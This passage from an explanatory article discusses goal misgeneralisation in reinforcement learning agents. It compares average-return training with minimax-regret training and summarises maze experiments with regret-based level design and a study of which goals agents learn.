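| 2% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.98 |

At 1%, training that maximises the average favours the agent that runs to the end, even though that agent fails completely whenever the coin moves. At 5%, training favours the agent that seeks the coin. The switch comes at 2% only because the invented score is 0.98, so its agreement with the CoinRun result is a coincidence.

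One could instead choose the policy with the highest worst-case score. That score is 0 for running to the end and 0.98 for seeking the coin, so one would choose the coin-seeking policy however rarely the coin moves. But if some levels are impossible because a wall blocks every route to the coin, every policy has a worst-case score of 0, and this rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

Regret solves this problem by comparing a policy with the best that anyone could do in the same level. For a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, it is

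$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected return. In an impossible level, every policy has a regret of 0. In the example, an ideal agent would score 1 everywhere, so the largest regret is 1 for running to the end and 0.02 for seeking the coin. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

### What minimax regret guarantees

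*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) compares this objective with domain randomisation, which here means training on levels drawn from any fixed distribution. The paper divides levels into non-distinguishing and distinguishing ones. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the true goal, as when the coin is at the end. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal falls more than $C$ short of the optimal return for the true goal.

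Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the theorems cover policies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of it.

The first theorem shows that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best training average but pursues the wrong goal perfectly in use and falls more than $\beta C$ short on the true one. The proof uses a policy that always pursues the wrong goal. This policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. In use, it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of levels. The theorem shows only that training can end with such a policy.

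The second theorem states that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret optimum has an average return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for any mixture of levels in deployment. The policy is given full information about its level, so an ideal policy could be optimal in every level, with a maximum regret of 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this optimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, so its average regret over any mixture is also at most $\varepsilon$.

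Maximising average performance protects much less against failure in rare levels than in common ones. An average shortfall of 0.01 could come from a shortfall of 0.2 in levels that make up 5% of training, or from complete failure in levels that make up 1%.

The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't observe everything about its level. In the example of the slippery and rough tables, the compromise policy has a regret of 0.3 on both, and no policy without memory can do better in the worst case. If the agent then meets only slippery tables, it falls 0.3 short of the slippery specialist even though it is a perfect minimax regret policy. A third theorem adds this kind of gap to the bound. Since friction and mass are usually hidden from a robot, the strong form of the guarantee will seldom apply to dynamics randomisation.

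### Training on the levels with the most regret

To use the objective, a program has to find levels where the agent's regret is high, without knowing the best possible return. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced a method in which two agents play the same levels. The method estimates the first agent's regret as the second agent's best return minus the first agent's average return. A third network designs levels that make this difference large.

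Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two later methods in simulated mazes. Prioritised level replay draws random levels, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels, so it can produce more levels like those that are hard for the agent. The researchers trained all the agents with PPO, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents almost entirely on distinguishing levels.

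| Task | True goal | Wrong goal | Share that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | go to the top left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | go to the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

Below these shares, the randomised agents often went for the wrong goal, although they still did well in ordinary levels. The corner task needed a larger share than the 2% that was enough in CoinRun, so trainers can't rely on one figure for all tasks. In the dish task, training for much longer made the randomised agents only slightly more robust.

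The regret-based methods usually coped when distinguishing levels were rarer. In the corner task, they all generalised correctly when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, because they chose those levels for training much more often than chance. When ACCEL could use the exact best return, which the researchers calculated by solving each maze, it worked in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero.

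That calculation is not possible for most real tasks. The practical version estimated the best possible return in a level as the highest return the agent had achieved there. In the task with keys and chests, this estimate made ACCEL do worse than domain randomisation. Distinguishing levels had many keys but few chests, so the agent seldom opened the chests quickly by chance. Its highest past return was therefore low, and poor performance appeared to be the best possible.

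The methods must also be able to reach the right levels. When training included no distinguishing levels, level replay could not find any, and ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. Automatic domain randomisation has a similar limit, since it widens only the ranges of properties that the trainer has listed. Regret-based training also assumes that the reward is correct in rare levels, where designers may not have checked it. It also took longer in the two cheese tasks, about 80 minutes per run instead of 40, because the program had to play extra levels to estimate regret.

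These experiments used small mazes with full information, and even with the better methods the agent still failed at some cheese positions. They show that the objective can help, but not yet that it works for a robot that sees through a camera and has to deal with physics it cannot observe directly.

### Which goal does an agent learn?

If trainers could predict which wrong goal an agent is likely to learn, they would know what to vary. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time, so they had learned to follow the colour rather than the shape.

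In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how agents choose between objects. They used PPO to train 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Some agents learned one goal, and others learned two in sequence. The researchers then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects, 100 times per pair. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Using scores like chess ratings, calculated from some of the pairs, the researchers could predict which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the other pairs.

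Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem. Which has more influence can evidently depend on the particular shapes and colours. In these mazes, a cross was the most influential feature and black the least. Agents also retained goals from the first stage of training after the second, even when the second rewarded something else. If the two goals shared a feature, agents relied on it more and learned less about the new features.

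This could matter for domain randomisation that starts narrow and gradually widens. An agent that first learns in a simulator with the coin always at the end of the level might keep some preference for the end after the coin's position starts to vary. Brown and Young did not test gradual randomisation. One could test it by training two groups of agents on the same number of levels with moved coins, spreading those levels evenly through training for one group and saving them for the final stage for the other.
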